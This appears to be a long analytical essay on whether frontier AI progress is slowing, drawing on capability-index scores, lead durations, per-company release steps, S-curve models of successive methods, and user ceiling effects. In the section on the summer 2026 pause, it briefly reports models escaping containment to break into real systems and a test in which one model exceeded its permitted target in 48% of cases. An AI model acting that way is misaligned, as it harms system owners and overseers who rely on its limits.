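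Gains on older benchmarks can shrink because earlier models already scored so high. *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's improvement was smaller than GPT-4's on many benchmarks, and its reporter Alex Wilkins gave Lovely two examples. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, GPT-3 scored 44% and GPT-4 scored 86%, while GPT-5 added only a few points. GPT-5 could not have matched GPT-4's 42-point gain on MMLU, because only 14 points were left.

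Tests with more room for improvement show large gains. GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, solved 2.8% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 solved 65% in the comparison Lovely used, though OpenAI reported 74.9%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and GPT-5 Pro nearly 97%.

These examples have the opposite bias. Epoch AI also found dramatic gains in both generations, but it looked for well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled. Choosing tests this way will tend to show a large improvement. The time horizon is better evidence because it puts all the models on one scale, though it mostly covers software tasks.

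### How earlier releases used up GPT-5's surprise

Obsolete points out that reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas GPT-4 arrived when most people knew only much older technology. ChatGPT's first model was based on work nearly a year old, and OpenAI already had a far more capable unreleased model. GPT-4 therefore showed the public almost three years of progress at once. Competitors then began releasing models almost as soon as they had trained them.

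Peter Wildeford, who forecasts AI progress, made a similar case at GPT-5's launch. Wildeford called the model an incremental step but "very on-trend". The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 had already produced the shock that people expected from GPT-5. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, because it came closest to the change in approach that people associated with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

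On the index, GPT-4 scored 126.2 and GPT-5 scored 150.0, a gain of 23.8 points. By June 2025 o3-pro had reached 147.5, so about nine tenths of that gain was available before GPT-5 launched. GPT-5 added the remaining 2.5 points. If OpenAI had called o1 "GPT-5" in December 2024, the new generation would have started 16.5 points above GPT-4.

Wildeford had also forecast that GPT-5's time horizon would be 2 hours and 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR's estimate was 2 hours and 17 minutes, well inside that interval. The result counts against a slowdown, but also against the extremely fast gains that some people thought more reinforcement learning might bring in 2025, after OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024. GPT-5 wasn't a leap, and Wildeford argued that it should have been if they were right.

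Earlier releases can explain experts' disappointment better than the general public's. Wildeford estimates that about 98% of ChatGPT's users had free accounts, and few of them can have used o3 much, since OpenAI offered it to paying customers. For most free users, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, which scored about 129. They may have missed the large improvement to 150 because GPT-5 reached that score when reasoning at length, and free accounts didn't seem to get that setting at launch.

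### How long a model holds the lead

GPT-4 had the highest score on the index for 352 days. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks. Of these, o1 (98 days), o1-mini (96) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) led the longest. In the September data, no model had passed Fable 5 since June, so it led for about twelve weeks, until Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger models in the first days of September.

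The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* interprets its chart as showing both how long rivals needed to match an exceptional model and how much competition has intensified, with faster but smaller jumps from one leader to the next.

However, a short lead is weak evidence of fast progress. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even when it is well within the measurement error, so several nearly identical models could produce short leads without much improvement. The length of a lead is informative only when combined with the yearly gain. At 14 points a year, scores rise about 1.9 points in seven weeks, close to the average step of 1.8 in the table above.

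When one model leads for a long time, the highest public score isn't rising. During the year when GPT-4 seemed furthest ahead, nobody released a model that scored higher. The index has not had a slower stretch since the months after GPT-4's launch, even though people remember the model as the high point of progress.

### What a point on the index is worth

Index points have no natural unit, so it is hard to say whether 15 a year is a lot. Epoch AI calls absolute values "meaningless by themselves" and treats only comparisons between models as informative. A ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but only if a logistic curve describes benchmark performance well. Even if it doesn't, seven improvements in a row add up to more than any one of them on any scale where a higher number means a better model.

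Judging whether the total gain is large requires a comparison from outside the index. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", since many people have used both models. That jump took 29 months. The gain from GPT-5 to Fable 5 is about half as large and took ten months. At 14.9 points a year, a full jump would take about 19 months.

They also compared ability scores with time horizons. A straight line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon fitted well (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. This makes the effect of splitting progress easier to picture:

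| Gain | Points | Approximate change in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Average record step | 1.8 | 1.3 times as long |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | 12.5 | 5.6 times as long |
| One year at the same pace | 14.9 | 8 times as long |

A user can easily miss the step from a model that handles one-hour tasks to one that handles tasks of an hour and a quarter, but most people would notice a jump from one hour to a full working day. The conversion is rough because it is based on models from 2025 and earlier and may not hold for newer ones.

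A single overall score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but on software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who switched to the new leader would have moved to a weaker model for programming. Some changes in which model ranks first therefore depend as much on the mix of benchmarks as on progress.

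Perfect scores are also hard to fit with a logistic curve, which approaches 100% without reaching it. A perfect score would imply unlimited ability unless the software clips it to a slightly lower value. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of this value affects the results under Epoch's new Bayesian method. The problem should matter more as perfect scores become more common.

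In 2025, Wildeford raised the more basic doubt that an index made of benchmarks may rise faster than usefulness in ordinary work. Benchmarks mostly contain well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves models most on such tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard the organisation sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of its index. A high index score therefore doesn't show that a model can do this work to that standard. But because every model fell short, the pass mark doesn't show how much closer the newer ones have come.

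### Steps within one company

The fairest test is to follow one company at a time, since phone owners usually compare a new phone with the previous one from the same maker. The record on the index combines several companies, so its steps could be small simply because rivals keep narrowly overtaking one another. Rivalry doesn't account for every step, though. In the September data, OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes of leader from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Fable 5.

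The next table does this with the same scores. It includes OpenAI's standard models (not the Pro or Codex versions), Anthropic's Opus models, and each new Google model that beat the company's previous best.

| Series | Period | Steps in points | Average step | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | −0.4, 3.7, 3.2, 2.2, 2.4 | 2.2 | 12.0 |
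| Anthropic: Opus 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 5.5, 5.0, 1.0, 1.8, 3.9 | 3.4 | 17.7 |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash | June 2025 to August 2026 | 7.2, 1.6, 2.5 | 3.8 | 9.5 |

The objection is partly right, because competition divides progress into smaller steps than any one company's customers see. Steps between a company's own releases were larger than the average record step of 1.8 points, and about twice as large at Anthropic and Google. But each company's models also improved far more in a year than in a typical release, so the main argument doesn't depend on companies overtaking one another. Anthropic's high rate includes some catching up, since Opus 4.1 started 5.6 points behind GPT-5.

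OpenAI's rate of 12 points a year is lower than the 14.9 in the combined record, partly because the record moves from a standard model to more expensive ones. Pro versions use more computation on each answer, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3 points higher than GPT-5.5, which came out the same day. So customers could gain more by paying for a higher tier than by waiting for an average new release.

Four of the 13 upgrades were large enough that the old and new models' 90% intervals don't overlap. The new models were Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all released within twelve weeks, between 18 November 2025 and 5 February 2026. Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about AI agents that same winter. But GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, so anyone judging by that release alone would have seen no progress.

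More recent releases fit the same pattern. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 4 points higher than July's GPT-5.6 Sol, although it belongs to a higher tier. November's GPT-6.2 Astra, which is in the same tier as GPT-6 Astra, scored 5 points higher than that model on a different scale, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On that scale, GPT-6.2 Sol roughly matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

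## The case that progress comes in bursts, around apparent walls

Yearly averages hide large swings. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 23.5 points in the next 17 months. One explanation is that AI improves in bursts, with companies relying on one method until it yields little more and progress slowing until another takes over. The walls that people keep reporting would then be limits of a single method, which the next might overcome. If so, people who compare AI models to phones may be mistaking one method's slowdown for the end of growth.

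### How S-curves add up

In the simplest version of this model, total ability is the sum of several logistic curves, one for each method:

P(t) = Σ L / (1 + e^(−k·(t − tᵢ)))

L is the total gain from a method, k is its steepness, and tᵢ is the moment when method i has delivered half its gain and is improving models fastest. If three methods are each worth 10 points and have a steepness of 4 per year, each goes from 10% to 90% of its gain in about 13 months, with a peak rate of L·k/4, or 10 points a year. Whether the total looks smooth or jagged depends on the time between the methods' midpoints, tᵢ.

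| Time between methods | Fastest pace | Slowest pace between methods | Gain in the slowest 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 10.2 points a year | 3.6 points a year | 5.2 points |
| 3 years | 10.0 points a year | 0.2 points a year | 0.35 points |

With 1.5 years between methods, progress is uneven but never stops. With three years between them, the pace stays below 1 point a year for about 14 months, and anyone measuring progress then would see a wall. The next method may already exist by then, but a year before its midpoint it has delivered less than 2% of its gain, so outsiders can hardly tell it from a failed idea.

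The model's fit to the past is weak evidence, because enough curves of different sizes can fit almost any history. The model also doesn't predict that another method will arrive. The past episodes are more informative because they show whether a method actually stopped producing gains and whether a new one replaced it.

### A wall in 2022 and a flat year after GPT-4

The best-known early claim of a wall is Gary Marcus's March 2022 essay in the magazine *Nautilus*, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on data, the approach behind all current language models. Marcus argued that bigger models had become more fluent without gaining real comprehension, and that performance might not keep improving with size.

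Later that month, researchers at DeepMind showed that companies had been training large models on far too little text for the models' size. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, beat DeepMind's own Gopher, which had 280 billion. ChatGPT followed in November and GPT-4 in March 2023, a year and four days after the essay, so pretraining evidently still had plenty of room for improvement in 2022.

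Marcus was closer to right about reliability, since four years of rapid progress had reduced hallucinations but not eliminated them. In a September 2026 test by Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, meaning it gave a wrong answer about half the time when it didn't know the right one. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 92%.

The index had its flattest year after GPT-4, with the record rising from 126.19 in March 2023 to 126.51 in February 2024. This nearly matches the slowest 12 months in the three-year example above, but only by coincidence, since the example's numbers are arbitrary. The cause was probably different too.

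In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI made no progress in the year after GPT-4's release, while other companies caught up. OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of June 2023 scored 121.9, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 126.0, so neither beat the original. When GPT-4 came out, the best model from any other company in the data was Meta's LLaMA-65B, at 109.7. Anthropic's Claude 2 reached 119.5 in July, and Claude 3 Opus took the record the following February. The best score from a rival thus rose by almost 17 points during that year. This would be surprising if the method had stopped producing gains, but it makes sense if few companies could yet train a model on GPT-4's scale.

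GPT-4 was also about 3 points above the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted to models of its kind, while Claude 3 Opus was nearly 3 points below it. The 90% intervals for both models are 7 to 9 points wide, so the true gain from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus could have been several points or zero. By October 2024, the best model without reasoning training had reached 134.3. Pretraining and the older kinds of post-training had added nearly 8 points in eight months.

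### Pretraining slows and reasoning models take over

The most serious claim that progress had hit a wall came in November 2024. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg then reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

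Sutskever explained the limit at a conference in Vancouver that December. Computing power keeps growing, but there is only one internet, and companies had already used most of its text. He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end".

The replacement, OpenAI's first reasoning models, had come out two months before these reports, and one of them, o1-mini, already held the record on the index. The finished o1 raised the record by 6 points in December. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, so it is possible to check how disappointing the model really was.

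| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (updated version) | November 2024 | no | 129.4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 142.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | no | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | yes | 139.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | 141.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | no | 137.6 |

GPT-4.5 scored 8 points higher than GPT-4o and was the best model without reasoning training. It was about 2 points above the trend for such models, so larger pretraining runs still improved models. But it scored 5 points below the older o1 and cost five times as much, at $75 per million input tokens. In April, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5's score for $2. Scaling up pretraining had become a slow and expensive way to improve a model, and companies had found a better way in reasoning training.

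The new method's effect is clearest in the two DeepSeek models, because the company built both on the same pretrained base. R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, both from July 2025, differ by almost as much, scoring 144.8 with reasoning and 139.0 without. The record for non-reasoning models rose by about 6 points a year, so reasoning training added roughly a year's worth of progress to a finished base. The critics who saw post-training as mere tuning in 2025 were wrong about at least reasoning training.

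The timing fits less neatly, because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the start of faster growth on the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and says only that the two roughly coincide. Either the estimated date is a few months early or something else sped up progress first. Progress had probably already sped up when people were reporting a wall, as Todd also points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

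### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. People who expect progress in bursts often cite it as one, although no wall came before it. According to Todd, it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the index, which probably contains more programming and agent tasks.

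Mythos Preview looks less dramatic on the public index. Epoch AI had not published a score for it, but outside estimates put it at about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. A score near that would have beaten the record of 158.6 but been close to the trend line, which was at 159.5 that week.

Todd considered four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after lagging behind.
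- Anthropic had increased its training computation by an unusually large amount.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on such tasks keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company that increases its training this much at once gets some future progress early, but can't keep increasing it at the same rate. In that case a slower period should follow, as in the model of stacked curves. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to its human researchers and kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check which method was responsible.

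Results from the next models were inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the announcement, scored 1 point higher than Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's ordinary customers saw a small improvement while the company had a much stronger model. The next two record-setting models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the trend line, well within the normal variation around it.

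By November METR had more evidence from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's assessment that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). A single jump doesn't explain this well on its own, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos also fits the data if progress afterwards was about 1.6 times as fast as before. However, dprkay started out expecting this pattern, and METR could publish very little of the underlying data.

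nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, offered another explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Neither company has sped up twice. Both changes could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have adopted later. Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, so the delay would have to be in the scale of the training rather than its first use.

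If nostalgebraist is right, one method can cause separate bursts at different companies, and the overall record can keep rising while one company is between bursts. Both companies would also be on the same curve and might reach its flat part at similar times. METR instead thinks AI doing AI research probably caused most of Anthropic's speedup. That effect should grow as the models improve, at least until something else limits it.

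### The pause of summer 2026

Summer 2026 is a useful test because people asked whether progress had paused before anyone outside the companies knew how the pause would end. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. Epoch AI lists 20 more models released by 13 August, none of which beat it. Claude Opus 5 came closest with 161.6, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 161.1.

On 19 August the technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, wrote "we're sort of paused?" and compared the situation to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. Siegler thought the companies might be afraid of what their newest models could do, after models that were supposed to be contained had broken into real computer systems. But Siegler also gave less flattering possible reasons, including that the companies wanted to control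 their spending before selling shares to the public, wanted to keep competitors out, or had run out of computing power.

The pause was not unusually long. Fable 5 held the record for twelve weeks, two fewer than o1 did. Progress also continued below the record. By the end of July, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from cheaper tiers, had nearly caught up with Fable 5.

Stronger models arrived in the first days of September. Lee's figure of 166 for GPT-6 Astra comes from a version of the index that had also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to 162. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, gave 165.3 for Astra's release date. The record was therefore back on the earlier trend, and extending the line through the summer would have given a good forecast.

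A second index, from Artificial Analysis, shows the same recovery. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 each scored 53 points in September, 6 more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost about 60% more per task than Sol, so some of this gain came from a more expensive model. But Astra matched Fable 5.1 at less than half the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63), so higher spending can't explain all of it.

In mid-November Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 points and Claude Opus 5.5 with 59. These scores are not directly comparable with September's, because the scale had since shifted up by about 4 points. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the same scale, a gain that took less than three months.

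Caution explains part of the summer gap. Siegler reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had held models back, and that OpenAI was pausing development of some while it worked on possible safety problems. News that OpenAI had paused Astra's development came out on 18 August. About two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and released it within two days, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). So when Siegler was asking about a pause, OpenAI already had some version of a model that would soon beat the record.

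OpenAI had reason to be careful. Its *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test based on an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its permitted target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. These results fit the idea that safety work took up some of the summer, although OpenAI doesn't say how long it took.

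But caution can't explain all twelve weeks. The OpenAI pause became public ten weeks after Fable 5's release, and there is no evidence that Astra was ready in June or July. Government vetting explains even less, because in mid-August the White House had still only proposed vetting models before release. Ordinary variation in release dates probably accounts for most of the gap, and caution for the last few weeks.

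### Whether another method will arrive in time

Getting past earlier walls does not guarantee that AI developers will get past the next one. People can call a wall "apparent" only after someone has got past it, so a list of apparent walls leaves out any that lasted. Other technologies have reached lasting limits. Airliners cruise at about the same speed as they did in the late 1950s, although engineers have greatly improved them in other ways.

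Progress has also resumed after an apparent wall fewer times than it seems. In 2022 pretraining still had plenty of room to improve, and in 2023 rivals were catching up with one exceptional model. The late-2024 reports and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 concern the same model and the same limit. Mythos Preview was a jump that didn't follow an apparent wall, and summer 2026 was mostly a gap between releases. That leaves one clear case in which a method slowed down and another took over, the change from pretraining to reasoning. It is an important case, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often a new method restores progress when an old one slows.

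The claim that every slowdown is temporary can never be proved wrong, since the next method might always be a year away. The forecast is useful only if it includes a date by which progress should resume.

The best reply is that companies work on several methods at once rather than waiting for one to fail. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds that a growing share of gains comes from work done after pretraining, though adding computing power to pretraining still improves models. Since reasoning models arrived, companies have improved pretraining and reasoning together.

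Having several methods helps most if they fail for different reasons. If each of three methods had a 30% chance of stalling in a given year, and these chances were independent, all three would stall together in only 2.7% of years. But the real chances are linked, because every method needs chips, money and skilled researchers, and reasoning training works better on a strong pretrained base. A shortage of computing power could slow them all at once.

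According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. That evidence covers one company in late 2026 and supports few conclusions about the end of the decade. Bengio and colleagues consider a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030.

### How to recognise a real wall

A flat record alone is weak evidence, as the summer of 2026 showed. The case for a wall would be much stronger if several things were true at once:

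- No leading company was improving, including those that had been behind.
- Their unreleased models were no better than their public ones.
- Larger pretraining runs, more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer all brought little.
- Models had stopped improving on tests that still had room for higher scores.

Companies would also have to be spending as much as before, since a voluntary pause or a shortage of money can stop scores from rising even when there is no technical limit. Outsiders can check the public scores, but they usually have to rely on the companies for the rest.

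A wall could also appear in real work before it appears in benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses OpenAI's internal data on the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure. This gap doesn't by itself show a slowdown, because models could be much worse at messy work than at benchmarks and still be improving quickly. But the length of the tasks OpenAI's models could complete also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. That slow growth is more worrying for people who expect rapid progress, though the data cover only four months at one company.

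Epoch AI's forecast for the index gives a rough estimate of how long Fable 5's record had to stand before it became real evidence of a slowdown. The forecast includes a 90% interval for the score of the next record-setting model, and the lower edge of that interval passed Fable 5's score around 17 September, about 100 days after Fable 5's release. From then on, a model that only just beat Fable 5 would have been unusually weak. The new models arrived sooner, after about 85 days. Even after 100 days, one new record in twenty should fall below the interval by chance if the trend continues.

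A record that stayed flat for four or five months would suggest that progress had slowed, but it takes much longer to tell a lasting wall from a gap between methods. The record was flat for 352 days in the year after GPT-4, and the example with three years between methods has a slow period of about 14 months, so even a full flat year would not show that progress had ended.

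## The case that models keep improving while most users stop noticing

The technology writer Om Malik argues in *AI models are having their iPhone moment. What's Next?* (June 2026) that models can keep setting records while the public loses interest in them. He agrees that new models are starting to feel as "ho-hum" as new iPhones, but he thinks the comparison is misleading. Phones drew less attention because their yearly gains shrank, whereas he sees AI capability still accelerating. He compares AI instead to fibre-optic cable, whose capacity kept growing long after people stopped talking about it. He expects that by 2028 people will ask only what new things a product can do, not which AI it uses.

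### Processors, phones and fibre

Malik's first example of a real slowdown is the computer processor. PC makers used to advertise clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. Intel's Pentium 4 started at 1.4 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) in November 2000 and reached 3.8 in 2004, and then the race ended because of heat. The power a chip uses is roughly

P ≈ C · V² · f,

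where C is the electrical capacitance of its circuits, V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors needed less voltage, so engineers could raise f without overheating the chip. By about 2005, lower voltages made transistors leak too much current. V stopped falling, and any increase in f meant more heat.

Malik is right about clock speed. The fastest desktop processors reached about 6 gigahertz in 2023, only 1.6 times the 2004 figure. But clock speed is a poor measure of processor performance. Apple's M1 chip from 2020 runs at 3.2 gigahertz, a lower clock speed than the last Pentium 4s, yet it does ordinary work several times as fast. John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth in processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year until 2011 and about 3.5% a year after 2015. Progress did slow down, but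 substantial gains continued for about ten years after clock speed stalled.

His account of phones is partly right. He dates the plateau to between 2013 and 2015, and the worldwide replacement cycle did start to lengthen after 2015. But he is wrong that the cycle was once annual.

Malik's argument depends mostly on the fibre comparison. Engineers found that one strand of glass can carry many signals at once if each uses a different colour of light, a technique called wavelength-division multiplexing. A fibre's capacity is the number of colours times the data rate of each. In the mid-1990s a typical long-distance fibre carried one signal at 2.5 gigabits a second. Malik gives 51.2 terabits a second for a modern system, about 20,000 times as much. On those figures, capacity doubled roughly every two years for three decades, and much of that growth used cable already in the ground.

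Some of his details are wrong. Carriers began using 100 gigabits per colour around 2010, not in the early 2000s. He also writes that today's networks use about 1/60,000th of what a fibre could carry, but by his own figures they can use about a twelfth (51.2 of 600 terabits). His number may come from the rate of a single colour twenty years ago, 10 gigabits, which is 1/60,000th of 600 terabits. So a single fibre is much closer to its limit than he suggests. Operators can still lay more fibres, but that costs far more than changing the equipment at each end.

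Fibre also didn't grow as quietly as Malik says. He writes that nobody covered it, although he also recalls reporting on it with excitement as a young journalist. Optical networking was one of the great investment crazes of the late 1990s. Shares in Ciena, which made the equipment, lost more than 95% of their value after 2000, and much of the new cable lay unused for years. People stopped talking about fibre partly because it worked and partly because they had lost so much money on it. Malik expects something similar for AI investors and advises them to look at Ciena's first ten years on the stock market.

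### Whether AI can disappear from view like fibre

Improvements in a model are easier to notice than extra capacity in a cable, at least for people who ask the model hard questions, because a stronger model gives different answers. A video looks the same however much spare capacity the cable has, so users notice extra capacity only as shorter waits.

Fibre also stayed out of sight because the public never dealt with it directly. Telecom engineers compared and chose the equipment. The same may be happening with AI, as software increasingly calls models on people's behalf. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes traffic on a service that gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. Accounts that behave like agents sent 19% of the service's tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In October their conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for accounts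 that behave like people. Someone who reads only the final result has little reason to know which model produced it. However, the accounts are classified by behaviour, so a person may be closely watching some of these agents. Agents also still make only about a fifth of all requests.

Rory Bathgate of ITPro saw early signs of this in early 2025. In *We need to stop caring about AI model releases*, he guessed that most people who use Microsoft Copilot at work could name the company behind the model but not the version. He compared models to car engines, which fascinate enthusiasts and hardly anyone else. This is one journalist's impression, with no survey to support it. Malik's forecast for 2028 has a similar weakness. He suggests watching for people to stop discussing benchmarks but doesn't say how to measure that, so both sides could claim to have been right.

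### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when a measure can't show further improvement because results are already near its maximum. This happens with saturated benchmarks and with people's impressions. The logistic curve behind Epoch AI's index shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a new model's ability rises enough to add 2 to the curve's input. One user asks 500 easy questions a year, and another asks 500 hard ones.

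| User | Correct, old model | Correct, new model | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 98.2% | 99.8% | from 9 to 1 |
| Hard questions | 11.9% | 50.0% | from 440 to 250 |

Both users have received the same improvement. The second can now hand over half of their work, while the first sees one fewer failure every six or seven weeks. After another upgrade of the same size, the first user would see a failure about once every six years. Real users notice even less, because they overlook some wrong answers and often can't tell which of two good answers is better.

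The first user would be just as bored if progress had stopped, so boredom among people with easy questions is evidence of neither a slowdown nor the acceleration Malik claims.

People's votes on answers to their own questions on Arena (formerly LMArena) suggest that many users are near such a ceiling. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings between 1,481 and 1,503 in March. The ratings work like those in chess, where a player who is d points ahead should win a share of

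1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 22-point lead means that voters preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's only 53% of the time. Even DeepSeek's model, 79 points behind Anthropic's, should win 39% of votes against it. The report concludes that the top models are converging. But the gaps would also be narrow if voters asked easy questions, even if the models differed a lot on hard ones. The votes alone don't show which explanation is correct.

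### The dispute over "good enough"

If models already do nearly everything many users ask of them, those users may not need better ones. Olivia Moore, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in August 2026 that models are already good enough for many tasks. Her firm has a stake in the question because it backs startups that build products on other companies' models and earn more when a cheap model will do. A month earlier, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025, had said that people have been making this kind of argument since GPT-4 and have been wrong each time.

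Moore and Ball are partly talking about different things. On any fixed list of tasks, the share that models do well enough can only grow as models improve, which supports Moore's view. But people also add tasks to the list. Few programmers in 2023 thought of leaving a model to work alone for a day, so few complained that GPT-4 couldn't do it. The failed predictions Ball lists are a good reason to doubt anyone who says that people in general have no use for better models. They are weaker evidence about a single task such as translation, where the claim may already be true.

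*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on this, drawn from traffic on OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Programmers relied on models close to the frontier, while people mostly used considerably weaker ones for role-play and translation. Nine tenths of all tokens went to models well below the strongest available, and for many uses the extra ability did not seem to justify the higher price. Ceiling effects would produce this pattern, although price and taste also play a part. Someone writing a story with a chatbot may care more about its style, or how rarely it refuses, than its math score.

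During 2025 the average price per token on OpenRouter stayed about the same, even though the price of any given level of ability was falling fast. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as demand for better models, because customers spent the savings on more capable ones. Then, between early January and late November 2026, the number of paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price fell by 84%, as OpenRouter reports. Agents account for some of the fall, since they reread the same text many times and providers charge only about an eighth of the normal input price for text they have stored. But customers also moved to cheaper models. The share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 31% to 78% in a year.

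Vercel, whose gateway also routes developers' requests to many companies' models, saw the same shift. Open-weight models handled 11% of its tokens in April and 29% in June, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that by August they handled 56% of tokens but accounted for only 14% of spending. Those shares imply that a closed-model token cost nearly eight times as much on average as an open-weight one. Customers probably wouldn't pay that much more if they thought the cheaper models were good enough for everything. On these platforms, Moore seems to be right about most of the token volume and Ball about most of the spending.

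### How fast developers change models

Buyers of a mature product upgrade more slowly, so how quickly people switch models tests whether they have stopped caring about new ones. If traffic leaves at a constant rate, the six-week half-life Cawley reported for models on Vercel means that customers stay with a model for an average of about 8.7 weeks (6/ln 2). People keep a phone about 21 times as long.

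Part of that difference comes from growth. Vercel's token volume rose by 29% in June alone. At that pace, if all the additional traffic went to newer models, an older model's share would halve in about twelve weeks even if it lost no customers. On OpenRouter, where weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion to 250 trillion tokens within a year, its share would halve in about nine weeks. Phones have no comparable effect because the number in use grows by only about 2% a year. Still, growth at Vercel's June rate is too slow to explain a six-week half-life on its own.

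Existing customers were also switching models. Vercel looked at thousands of teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July. Three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models from one month to the next, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

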